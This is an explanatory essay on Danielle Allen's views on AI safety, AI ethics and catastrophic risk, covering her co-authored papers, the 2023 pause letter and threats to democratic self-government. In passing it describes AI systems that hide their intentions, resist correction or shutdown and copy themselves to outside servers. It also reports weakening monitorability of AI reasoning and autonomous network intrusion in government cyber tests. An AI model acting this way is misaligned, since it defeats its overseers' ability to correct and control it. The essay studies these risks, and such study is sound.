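# Danielle Allen on AI Safety, AI Ethics and Catastrophic Risk

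## AI safety, AI ethics and Allen's record with both

Danielle Allen is a political philosopher at Harvard University, where she directs the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at the Kennedy School. She writes on constitutional democracy, citizenship and the technologies that alter both. In her work on artificial intelligence (AI), most of it co-authored, she criticises much of the thinking behind forecasts of human extinction and regards the choice between present harms and future catastrophes as a false one. Yet she also signed the 2023 call to pause the training of the largest AI systems. This combination is unusual because the people who study AI's dangers have largely sorted themselves into two communities, which were on bad terms by 2023.

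### The two communities

The AI safety research and policy community is most concerned with extreme harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and extinction. The AI ethics community is most concerned with harms AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis, since both fields study how AI affects society and how to make the outcome good.

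The safety argument starts from the premise that human minds are unlikely to be the best possible, since evolution produced them by a crude search. Engineers may therefore build machines that far exceed people in the abilities that matter for gaining power, and may do so soon. Such a machine could pursue almost any goal, because high intelligence does not by itself bring humane values, a claim the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Almost any goal would also give the machine reason to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions until it can resist correction. Alignment research therefore tries to give AI systems goals that match human values. Häggström judged in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for doing this.

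AI ethics does not depend on a forecast of this kind, because its researchers study systems that are already in use and can count the people those systems harm. Their subjects include software that reproduces racial bias, deepfakes that mislead voters, the loss of privacy, and the energy that training consumes.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He had assumed that "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant nearly the same thing, but he soon told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". The ill feeling became public in the spring of 2023, when two open letters put AI's extreme risks on front pages. Critics in AI ethics complained that the subject was taking attention away from other problems, and some suspected that its promoters meant it as a distraction. The AI ethicist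 Meredith Whittaker called existential risk a "ghost story". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention but ranked them below the threat of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence.

Häggström expected equal hostility on both sides but concluded that calls for the other side to withdraw come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He places himself closer to AI safety and relies on his own reading and conversations, so this is an informed participant's account. AI safety's restraint may also reflect its success rather than tolerance, since a community that had just won the world's attention had little reason to ask the other one to be quiet. The conflict stems from two separate disagreements, over whether the extreme risks are real and over whether attention gained by one field is lost to the other. Häggström regards the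 second as an open empirical question.

### *How AI Fails Us*

More than a year before those letters, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticized the goal that the leading AI laboratories were pursuing. Allen was one of its seven authors, as was Kate Crawford, whose research on the social costs of AI the paper cites as part of its evidence of present harm. The authors thanked Andrew Critch and Allan Dafoe for comments, and both later signed a public statement on extinction risk. Critch and Dafoe did not necessarily endorse the paper, but it drew on people from both AI ethics and AI safety.

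The paper criticizes what its authors call "actually existing AI", a phrase adapted from "actually existing socialism", which described socialism as practised rather than as an ideal. They saw the danger in the goal of exceeding human capabilities as fast as possible, and did not object to the underlying techniques, many of which they thought useful. They chose not to target artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, because many of them thought the idea too poorly defined to oppose, and they feared that opposing it would give it substance.

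Allen and her co-authors drew three shared commitments from the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. The laboratories measure success against human abilities, which they hope to surpass (competition). They value machines that work without human input or oversight (autonomy). They also concentrate capital and decision-making in a small group of engineers (centralization).

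On this account, centralization follows from the other two commitments, even if nobody wants it. If a laboratory judges a system by how well it matches people without their help, each person whose judgement goes into the system detracts from the achievement, while extra computing power adds to it. Laboratories that compete on this measure will spend more on computing and involve fewer people, and those few will direct very large sums. The authors' example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year, and a staff of about 150 developed the model. The authors estimated that this ratio of money to people was roughly the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, in 1975. They also rewrote OpenAI's mission statement, replacing artificial general intelligence with "universal central planning".

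This derivation is weaker than it looks. Three slogans are thin evidence for what an industry believes, and the authors concede that autonomy is hard to find in the Facebook slogan and that DeepMind often avoided a single-minded comparison with humans. The reasoning also explains small teams better than it explains concentrated ownership. A company that wanted only to assist human workers might have similar computing costs, and those costs alone could concentrate ownership of the technology, whatever its builders thought about autonomy.

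Siddarth and colleagues describe two visions of the future that reinforce each other. In the hopeful one, a small, well-funded group reaches the distant goal and everyone benefits. In the fearful one, failure to reach it under tight enough control brings significant and "potentially existential" risk. Both visions require a few people to control the systems, so fear of catastrophe ends up supporting the same concentration of power as the promise of abundance. Siddarth and colleagues do not estimate how likely the catastrophe is and focus instead on what belief in it is used to justify.

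Allen and her co-authors do have a technical objection to alignment research, based on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a system that optimises a measurable target to overshoot it at the expense of whatever the target stood for. A platform that maximises clicks, for example, may promote outrage. They argue that machines built to pursue ambitious goals on their own are especially prone to this failure, and that the field builds such machines while naming them as the main source of long-term danger. They would instead build limited systems, tied closely to human institutions, in which less can go wrong. Their position here is closer to AI safety than their tone suggests, because they accept much of the danger but dispute the remedy. They also credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading figure in AI safety, for proposing machines that stay uncertain about their goals and keep checking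 with people.

"How AI Fails Us" groups AI ethics and AI safety in a first "lane" of work, which accepts autonomous systems as necessary or likely and tries to limit the damage. Allen and her co-authors call the standard work of AI ethics crucial for as long as the present industry holds power. But they think such efforts cannot cure the underlying fault, just as a more diverse aristocracy could not have cured the injustice of Old Regime France, and may do harm by making the industry look respectable. They prefer work that abandons the goal of autonomous intelligence altogether, such as Wikipedia and the online platforms through which Taiwan's government has consulted its citizens. They want new technology to complement people, widen participation and let many approaches develop side by side. The paper thus presents the AI ethics and AI safety communities, which were about to quarrel in public,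 as making the same mistake of trying to restrain a project that society could redirect.

### What the years since 2021 have overtaken

Several of the paper's claims about the limits of AI have not held up. The paper called the vision of autonomous, general machine intelligence "theoretically unpersuasive and even implausible". As of late 2026, general-purpose models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The paper also argued that intelligence is not one general quality, and that within the limits of real time and space, different structures may be vastly better at different tasks. However, one family of models now does expert work in programming, mathematics and medicine. A footnote claimed that such systems never do what people do and succeed only at a task redefined to suit the machine, but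 people now give them ordinary work in ordinary language.

The thesis that intelligence is social has held up better. Language models learn from the writing of enormous numbers of people, which is at least consistent with the authors' view that the human contribution to AI should be recognised and paid for. In *Prof. Allen*, a later interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Selcuk Gultasli asked Allen about the paper, and she stood by its premise that human and machine intelligence both come in many varieties. She values that variety as a source of creativity, and benchmark results could not refute that judgement.

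The economic case is harder to assess. The authors blamed automation for weak productivity growth and for workers' falling share of income, but their figures cover the decades before modern language models, and they admitted that automation in that period did not use the tools now called AI. They extended this evidence to AI by analogy.

The paper's central argument about power did not depend on AI falling short. If anything, it grows stronger when the systems work, since control of a machine that can do most valuable work is worth more than control of one that cannot. Allen told Gultasli that the problem of concentrated private power over AI "has already emerged". Two supporting arguments did depend on AI's limits. The first was that central control is an illusion because planners cannot take in enough detail from the ground, as the Soviet case showed. A machine that can absorb far more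 detail weakens that comparison. The second was that pursuing autonomous AI is wasteful, so society would lose little by giving it up. With capable systems, giving it up would be a real loss, and a defender of the paper now has to show that a wider distribution of power is worth it.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risk from AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The letter described a race between laboratories to build "digital minds" that their creators could not understand or control. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months.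 Harvard Kennedy School reported that Allen was among the early signatories.

Allen first publicly explained her support for a pause in AI development by pointing to everyday harms. In a 2023 GBH interview, *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development of artificial intelligence*, she cited misinformation, software that can impersonate anyone with a digital footprint, and layoffs in the technology sector. She wanted governments to hold a global convention and establish the pause themselves.

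Allen (2023) gave a fuller reason in April in a Washington Post column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*. She argued that the design of representative government relied on distance to limit faction, because people with extreme views lived far apart and could not easily combine. Social media removed that limit, and reformers had only begun to look for a replacement, such as ranked-choice voting, when generative AI arrived and helped bad actors spread misinformation faster. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, she wrote that a healthy democracy would put the new technology to good use, defend against those who abuse it, and plan for the economic upheaval. She doubted that American democracy was ready to do this, and gave that doubt as her reason for signing.

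So Allen's case for a pause was chiefly about institutions. She also made an argument closer to AI safety, that the time had come to regulate "an intelligence that functions in ways we cannot predict". Her short-term proposals would serve both the AI safety and AI ethics communities. She asked for faster work on technical standards, a look at "compute governance" (regulating the computing power that large models need), and public money for outside auditors who could establish what models can do and what data they take in. A pause would also give governments time to try out the new tools in their own work.

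Allen's signature is somewhat at odds with the 2021 paper, because a letter about ever more powerful digital minds assumes the picture of machine intelligence that the paper had rejected. But the letter's practical demand, that the few leading laboratories stop and let others catch up with what they were doing, ran counter to the concentration that Allen and her co-authors feared.

Many other signatories had reservations too. For *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with "almost every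 line" but signed because technology leaders were at last saying in public that AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough to stop. Others worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the growing power of a few companies. One, Benjamin Rosman, doubted that democracies could cope with the volume of AI-generated falsehoods, a concern close to Allen's own.

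The sample is not enough to show how opinion divided among all 50,000 signatories. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it was very small and biased. They reached only early signatories, and their questionnaire did not ask directly about extinction. The responses do establish that people signed for very different reasons, and that a signature is poor evidence of belief in an AI apocalypse. Struckman and Kupiec do not name Allen as a participant, so the column remains the better source for her motives.

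By November 2023 Allen thought the letter had caught policymakers' attention and pushed them towards regulation, according to *What is at stake with AI?* (2023), The Daily Targum's report on her talk at Rutgers University. That is a more modest success than a pause, but the letter's author told Semafor in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate one. At Rutgers Allen also returned to her theme of 2021, saying that about 100 people at OpenAI were deciding the design of models that would transform every part of life.

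Two later statements show how the public argument moved. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Dafoe signed it, and so did the political scientist Margaret Levi and Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, whom *How AI Fails Us* had also thanked for comments. Evidently people could be interested in the paper's democratic programme and also take extinction seriously. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further and called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". It has drawn 71,390 signatures. Neither statement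 is evidence of Allen's own view, since the signature she has explained in public is the one on the pause letter. But the 2025 statement's second condition concerns the public's consent, which the 2023 statement had left out.

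## What Allen means by catastrophic risk

Allen's fullest account of AI's dangers is a policy paper, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024). It sorts risks by how much they could destroy and by where they come from, then proposes rules for the companies that build the largest models. The six authors released it as a preprint in January 2024, and Omoaholo Omoakhalen joined them for the journal version (2025). Neither version's abstract mentions extinction. The later abstract lists 17 recommendations, compared with 16 in the preprint, and gives more prominence to power-sharing liberalism, Allen's political theory, which values people's freedom to take part in governing as much as their protection from interference.

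### Three definitions and a hard case

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, with "unacceptable" as the highest level. In the preprint, Allen and colleagues define three terms that people often use for risks at that level. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that "could overturn the whole structure and survival of a community". They call it genocidal risk when the danger is to one ethnic, religious or linguistic community, and existential risk when it is to all of humanity. Their example is nuclear weapons, which pose all three. One bomb can destroy a city, a state could aim its arsenal at a single people, and a general nuclear war would threaten everyone.

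The definitions set no minimum size for a community, so the destruction of a small town would count as a catastrophe. They also do not require the loss to be permanent, unlike a common definition of existential catastrophe in AI safety. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry from the effective altruism movement, defines it as an event that "destroys humanity's long-term potential". Permanently losing the chance of a better future would qualify even if everyone survived, but a disaster from which humanity fully recovered would not. However, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear which events count and that terminology varies.

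The phrase "structure and survival" is harder to apply to some cases than to the nuclear example. Suppose a ruling party uses AI to control a democratic country's police, courts and press, and cancels elections permanently, but nobody dies. It is unclear whether this would count as a catastrophe.

If an event must overturn both structure and survival to count, one that leaves every citizen alive does not qualify. Neither would a plague that killed a third of the population but left parliament, courts and markets working. On this reading, the term covers almost nothing less than annihilation. Even a permanent world dictatorship would not count as an existential risk as long as it kept its subjects alive, although the EA Forum's definition could include it.

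If overturning either one is enough, the country has suffered a catastrophe, and the same event worldwide would be existential. This reading is too broad, because it would include the end of apartheid, which overturned South Africa's political structure but which few people would call a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the definition this way also has to judge which structures deserve to last.

That judgement raises a difficulty. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by the loss of future value, because such definitions tie the whole field to one group's values. The same objection applies to a definition that includes structure, though not to one based on survival alone. Allen and her co-authors could answer that the structures worth protecting are those through which people govern themselves, as their theory implies. But they also hope to contribute to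 a vocabulary that all governments can share, and they admit that their emphasis on democratic governance is "problematic" for undemocratic societies. China's government could accept a definition of catastrophe based on mass death much more easily than one based on the loss of free elections.

"Survival" could also mean the survival of the community as a community. The definition of genocidal risk gives this reading some support, since a linguistic community can cease to exist while its members live on, if a state bans its language and scatters its families. Similarly, a self-governing people that loses self-government might no longer exist as that people. This reading fits the rest of the Roadmap best, but Allen and colleagues never state it. They list harms to democratic stability in a separate table and do not say whether any of these harms would be catastrophic. The word "whole" also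 counts against this reading, since families, firms and local associations can outlast a constitution.

### Where a risk comes from

Allen and colleagues distinguish capabilities risks, which come from what an AI system itself can do, from interaction risks, which come from how the system's abilities combine with the social or biological systems around it. They illustrate both with software that helps judges decide on bail. If engineers train the software on records that reflect racial bias, its predictions will reinforce that bias, which is a capabilities risk. The interaction risk arises as judges hand over more of their decisions to the software. The public may then stop seeing the courts as legitimate, and the judiciary becomes weaker as an institution.

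Better software would reduce the bias but might worsen the loss of legitimacy, because judges would have more reason to defer to it. An auditor can find bias by running the software on test cases, but those tests can't reveal a loss of legitimacy, which depends on how judges and citizens behave over years. The two risks are not fully separate, because the bias came from society and the predictions do harm only when a court acts on them.

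The distinction guards against determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's overall results from its internal properties. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) finds this mistake in much writing about future technology, which overlooks the social systems the technology will enter and the unexpected uses people will find for it. He treats the theory of existential risk from AI as a standard example of this kind of forward-looking ethics.

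A loss-of-control scenario contains both kinds of risk, though Allen and her co-authors do not work through one. If an AI agent inside a company copied itself to outside servers and resisted shutdown, its skill at breaking into computers would be a capabilities risk, which a laboratory could test for before release. The damage would then depend on who gave the agent passwords, how many other firms used the same model, and whether the staff could still do their work without it, all of which belong to interaction risk.

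The agent's willingness to disobey is harder to classify, because Allen and colleagues define capabilities as the functions a system is able to perform, and a system can be able to do something it has no tendency to do. AI safety research is largely about such tendencies. The Roadmap partly fills this gap by calling for tests of alignment alongside tests for the two kinds of risk.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person supplies the hostile purpose. The model's ability to find flaws in software is a capabilities risk, while a hospital's old computers and its dependence on them are part of the interaction risk. The Roadmap assigns governments the separate task of blocking bad actors. Allen and colleagues warn that hackers using AI could pose "unimaginably severe threats to global security" that only nations could once pose. Most attacks, such as shutting down one bank, would still fall well short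 of their definition of catastrophe because they would not overturn a community. An attack that cut off a country's electricity for months might do so.

### Low likelihood and strong precaution

Allen and colleagues are much less patient with forecasts of extreme risk from AI systems themselves. They write that philosophers, computer scientists and industry executives "have taken cues from science fiction" when imagining these dangers. The predicted disasters would arrive quickly, probably snowball, and require great foresight to prevent. Allen and colleagues think this work tends to favour "far-out and low likelihood" catastrophes on a massive scale.

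The Roadmap does not estimate the likelihood and offers little argument that it is low. Instead it refers readers to *How AI Fails Us*, which called general machine intelligence implausible, a claim that later progress has badly weakened. The comparison with science fiction does not show that the likelihood is low either, because where an idea comes from does not determine whether it is true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel three decades before Hiroshima, and the Roadmap itself uses nuclear weapons as its example of an existential risk.

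Yet the same paper proposes rules that would suit someone who took the forecasts seriously. A new regulator would license laboratories whose research is likely to produce models with new capabilities. The proposal went further than President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies with enough computing power to register with the Commerce Department but not to get a licence. Licensed laboratories would have to evaluate their models continuously, from training to use, and meet security standards. The regulator would also set "gating criteria", conditions that a model with new capabilities must meet before release.

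Government departments would take part in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour. The stated purpose is to find "potential catastrophic or existential risks". The government would need its own computing power to test models independently, so Allen and colleagues want the US Department of Energy to invest in it. They also call for a global accord in which governments would promise no first use of generative AI models against digital infrastructure or civilians, and no unregulated release of models as open source, which lets anyone obtain and alter them. In these proposals, they do not say which test results would be bad enough to block a release.

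A strict regime can be consistent with a low probability of harm, because the expected harm of an event is its probability multiplied by its size. In a hypothetical case, one danger has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The expected tolls are 500 and 10,000 deaths. A rule that halved the probability of the second danger would save 5,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as eliminating the first. Greaves describes the same reasoning for existential catastrophe, where even a tiny reduction in probability could plausibly have very high expected value.

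The result depends heavily on what "low" means. If the chance of the larger disaster is 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, expected deaths fall from 10,000 to 10, and the more likely danger deserves far more attention. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to rule out errors of this size. Describing a disaster as unlikely or enormous therefore does not show how much priority governments should give it.

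This arithmetic is awkward for Allen and colleagues to use, since they associate extreme-risk forecasts with people sympathetic to "utility mathematics". But they have other grounds for precaution. They describe AI as a technology "which we do not understand well", and that is a reason to test a system before releasing it. Many of their measures would also be useful even if there were no threat of extreme disaster. For example, public auditors who can search a model for dangerous abilities can also examine it for fraud and racial bias.

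These grounds support testing better than they support licensing or limits on open release. Licensing can keep small competitors out of the market, and a ban on unregulated open models leaves the most capable systems with the few companies that already control them. Allen and her co-authors warned against this concentration in 2021. Accepting it now makes sense only if extreme risks, even if improbable, are likely enough to act on, but their remarks about science fiction suggest that the probability is close to zero.

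### What the evidence of late 2026 changes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, now does much of the testing that the Roadmap asked for. It measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

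By December the institute had built a much harder network, Zero Energy. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, and its design had passed a security review, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

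In the Roadmap's terms, the test measured capabilities and left out most of the interaction. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result does not show that a customer could use the public version to attack a real company. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

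Users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. In July 2026 it reported that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent advances. A dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore be available to everyone within a year, which strengthens the Roadmap's case for rules on open release.

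The evidence on loss of control is less direct. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found many weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot guarantee how their systems will behave.

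The AI Security Institute had seen this in its own work when it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, and some AI agents did not behave as intended. The institute wants to understand and correct such behaviour before more capable models are widely used. An incident in a test is far from a catastrophe, but it supports the Roadmap's request to test models' alignment as well as their abilities.

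The abilities that extreme-risk forecasts assume can therefore no longer fairly be called "far-out". Existential risk may still be "low likelihood", since the institute's reports do not estimate the chance of any catastrophe and there are many steps between taking over a simulated network and overturning a society. But in late 2026 the case for that view has to rest on whether defenders, regulators and ordinary institutions would stop a capable system or a person using one, rather than on what machines are unable to do.

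## Loss of democratic power as a core harm

A government that cancelled elections without killing anyone might fall outside the Roadmap's definition of catastrophe, but under power-sharing liberalism it would still gravely harm its citizens. Allen set out this theory in her book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023), and the Roadmap applies it to technology. Positive liberties, the freedoms to vote, stand for office and shape common rules, are central to both.

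### From flourishing to self-government

Allen and colleagues start from the view that technology should advance human flourishing. They doubt that profit alone will achieve this, since chemical companies polluted water until regulators made them bear the cost. They argue that a society cannot steer technology until it has declared what technology is for.

They next propose that flourishing requires autonomy, which includes both negative and positive liberties. Negative liberties protect a person's body, property, conscience, expression and associations. Much AI regulation draws on the rules that protect consumers and research subjects, which mostly cover negative liberties.

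Autonomy requires democratic governance, because everyone lives under rules that other people help to make, and a person with no say in those rules does not fully govern her own life. Autonomy also requires a material basis. Allen and colleagues want everyone to have a place in the productive economy as well as an income, and they want workers to share power with the owners of capital.

It follows that losing a share in government is a harm in itself, even to people who are safe and well off. Allen and colleagues reject the bargain that autocrats offer their citizens, "prosperity at the price of freedom". They compare it to products that give users convenience and distraction but leave them unable to understand what is happening to them.

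The conclusion depends heavily on how Allen and colleagues define autonomy. They count a share in government as part of it, so losing that share reduces autonomy by definition. Someone who thinks of autonomy as control over work, faith and family could agree that people need it but deny that they need a vote. Allen and colleagues' main argument against this view is a claim about human nature, that people "need to chart their own courses in life".

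The loss to each citizen is better understood as a loss of equal standing. It cannot be a loss of control over results, because a single vote among millions changes almost nothing. For example, a wealthy foreign resident who cannot vote may have a good life, but her neighbours decide the rules she lives under and don't have to ask her.

The Roadmap lists several threats to democratic stability, including fraud, officials' reliance on opaque software, and a widening gap in power between the public and technology executives. Allen and her colleagues argue that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI begins to address harms to individuals and the economy but "overlooks" this category. That criticism is a little too strong, because the order called for ways to label synthetic content and directed agencies to watch for concentrated control of computing power and data. But neither measure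 gave citizens a larger say, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Collapse and singularity

The Roadmap names these threats but gives little detail on how they would develop. In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), Allen and E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, describe two routes, which they call collapse and singularity.

Collapse is the failure of the shared information that democratic decisions depend on. It could start with identity, because a fair election needs a reliable register of voters. States verify identity by people's bodies, the documents they hold or the secrets they know. AI makes many documents easy to forge, which pushes officials to rely more on secrets. But AI can also work out secrets, such as the name of someone's primary school, from scraps of public information. The US Social Security number is an especially weak secret,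 since Americans give it out routinely.

Privacy would weaken next. Allen and Weyl point out that a skilled intelligence analyst can already discover most of what people consider private, but such analysts are rare and expensive. Once software can do this work cheaply, a government can watch far more of its opponents, who then find it harder to organise.

The last step is the loss of a common picture of events. Allen and Weyl take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the lower classes receive digital entertainment that makes collective action impossible. The ruling elite can coordinate because its members all read the same printed newspaper.

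Allen and Weyl use "singularity" to mean the concentration of unaccountable power in few hands. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used the word for runaway technological change, and they argue that pursuing his kind of singularity leads to this concentration of power. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost at least $100 million, so few organisations could compete. Allen and Weyl also update the comparison of money and staff in *How AI Fails Us*. The Manhattan Project had a budget similar to OpenAI's in real terms but, by their count, more than a thousand times as many staff. It also had one limited purpose and disbanded afterwards, whereas OpenAI intended its technology to spread through most of the economy. Machines that replace workers would also shift income from labour to capital. If most people get their information from a few AI services, an autocrat could control that information by capturing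 only those services.

The simplest remedies for each danger make the other worse. Slowing AI down or putting it under central control might prevent collapse, but it would concentrate power in the controllers and could give autocracies the technical lead. Releasing open models would weaken the monopolies but also give forgers better tools. Autocracies have an easier task because they only need to avoid disorder.

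This reasoning does not fit easily with Allen's support for a pause ten months earlier. A short pause might avoid most of the problem if governments used it to build their own expertise, but a long one would be harder to defend by the same reasoning.

Allen and Weyl propose using AI and cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions, a strategy they call mobilization. Cryptography can let a person prove her age without revealing anything else about herself. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan platform groups citizens by how they rate one another's statements and finds points on which opposing groups agree. Anthropic has used Polis, a similar tool, to let members of the public help write the principles for its model Claude. That experiment also shows a limit of the strategy. Consulting people gives them a voice but no share of power unless the result is binding, and Anthropic remained free to ignore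 the answers.

The evidence for a rapid collapse is weak so far. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, look back at 2024, when many observers expected AI-generated fakes to disrupt elections around the world. Fakes appeared, but their effect was hard to detect. The internet was already full of misleading content, and it takes little sophistication to persuade people of what they already believe.

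Jackson and Woolley are more concerned about changes over years or decades. They distinguish these from extinction and runaway AI, which they regard as real risks that often get sensational treatment. One of their fears is that officials will use AI to replace communication with the public. A 2017 US consultation on internet regulation is a precedent. It drew 22 million responses, about a third from automated accounts that telecoms companies had created and another third from a single student. Generative AI makes this kind of manipulation easier, and pollsters may also begin to replace real voters with simulated ones.

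Even an accurate simulation of people's opinions cannot change those people the way discussion can. Jackson and Woolley cite experiments in which 500 American voters discussed divisive policies, after which their views moved closer together and they became less hostile to the other party. This matters for Allen and Weyl's own proposals, since they hope AI models will eventually act as interactive advisers that convey what groups of citizens think. Polis at least collects statements from real people, whereas a model that predicts those statements would give officials a reason to stop asking for them.

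Jackson and Woolley also expect chatbots to take readers and revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise. If that happens, collapse and singularity would both advance, because there would be fewer reliable sources and the companies that run the chatbots would have more control.

### Power that companies already hold

In her 2026 interview with Gultasli, Allen treats concentrated private power as an existing but not permanent problem. She thinks Europe's data-protection law and AI Act show that democracies can regulate technology companies, and that the United States currently cannot. She compares global technology companies to the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow and then struggled to control. She expects a similar fight between states and these companies, and believes states can win.

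Allen called for a "bill of rights against the powers of AI". Legal scholars would spell out what existing rights, such as free association and freedom from warrantless searches, require when AI makes surveillance easy. The bill would need to cover more than the U.S. Bill of Rights, which mostly restrains governments and not companies. The European data-protection law that Allen praises does bind companies.

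She also wants a new era of antitrust action, but she puts repairing democracy ahead of any particular rule. She said that asking which regulation would rein in a technology company is "operating at the wrong level". She argues that the United States must first reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, so that the people have the power to regulate the companies.

History only partly supports this order. Allen cites the antitrust campaigns of the early twentieth century as a model, but when the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, most American women could not vote and Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. A badly flawed democracy could therefore still break up a monopoly. Breaking up monopolies first may even make political reform easier, because it reduces the wealth that companies can spend on politics. Her order makes more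 sense as a ranking of importance than as a sequence of reforms.

### A comfortable society without control

Allen spoke in Paris in February 2025, while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting US agencies. According to the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, she compared three visions of what might follow. One, extreme corporate libertarianism, holds that a talented few deserve unchecked power. She favours another, plurality, in which technology complements people's varied abilities and helps them govern together.

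She placed "effective altruism or synthetic technocracy" between these. Under this model, the technology elite still grows rich, but people who lose out from automation receive a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Companies keep technical control, and the people keep a voice through the state. Allen warned that this could produce a divided society dependent on welfare, especially where the law treats political spending as a form of speech.

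The case is hard because everybody can still vote, so any loss of democratic power has to happen less directly. Jackson and Woolley suggest how it could happen. Wealthy elites have tolerated demands for redistribution partly because they needed educated workers, who could also bargain through unions. If AI does the work, citizens can no longer strike for a higher basic income, though they can still vote for one. Economic inequality then gives the rich more influence over government, which allows inequality to grow further, and democracy might survive only as a façade.

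However, most of this danger would disappear if a constitution guaranteed the income and strict laws kept company money out of politics. Pensioners already live on public payments, and few people think this makes them lesser citizens. A basic income could even strengthen democracy by giving people time for politics and the freedom to leave a bad employer.

Allen would still object that people want to use their own talents productively, and that empowerment is economic and social as well as political. This is a serious objection to the society she describes, but citizens who could still regulate the companies would not have lost their share in government. The Paris case therefore describes conditions under which people could lose democratic power, but it does not show that a basic income takes that power away.

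It is also doubtful that effective altruists want such a society. Their movement tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. William MacAskill, one of its founders, told the political theorist Yascha Mounk in an interview that it compares charities the way people compare investments. This method for giving money away does not settle who should control AI. The LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other Silicon Valley bosses as champions of basic income. Many effective altruists, meanwhile, want much tighter limits on AI companies because they fear human extinction.

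The name "synthetic technocracy" comes from an expansion of the computer game *Civilization VI*, not from effective altruists. The expansion lets players choose between synthetic technocracy, corporate libertarianism and digital democracy. Weyl adopted the three categories in RadicalxChange's *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*. He tried to be fair to each camp's view of itself, but was open about belonging to the digital democracy camp.

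Allen is right to warn that comparisons of measurable benefits may leave out political power. A donor can count the deaths that a malaria programme prevents much more easily than they can measure a community's control over its own affairs. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, objects that effective altruism relies on standard economics and treats the economy as if it were separate from ethics. Allen's warning is more convincing than her broader criticism, because she has not shown that effective altruists share a programme for a technocratic state.

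### When power passes to machines

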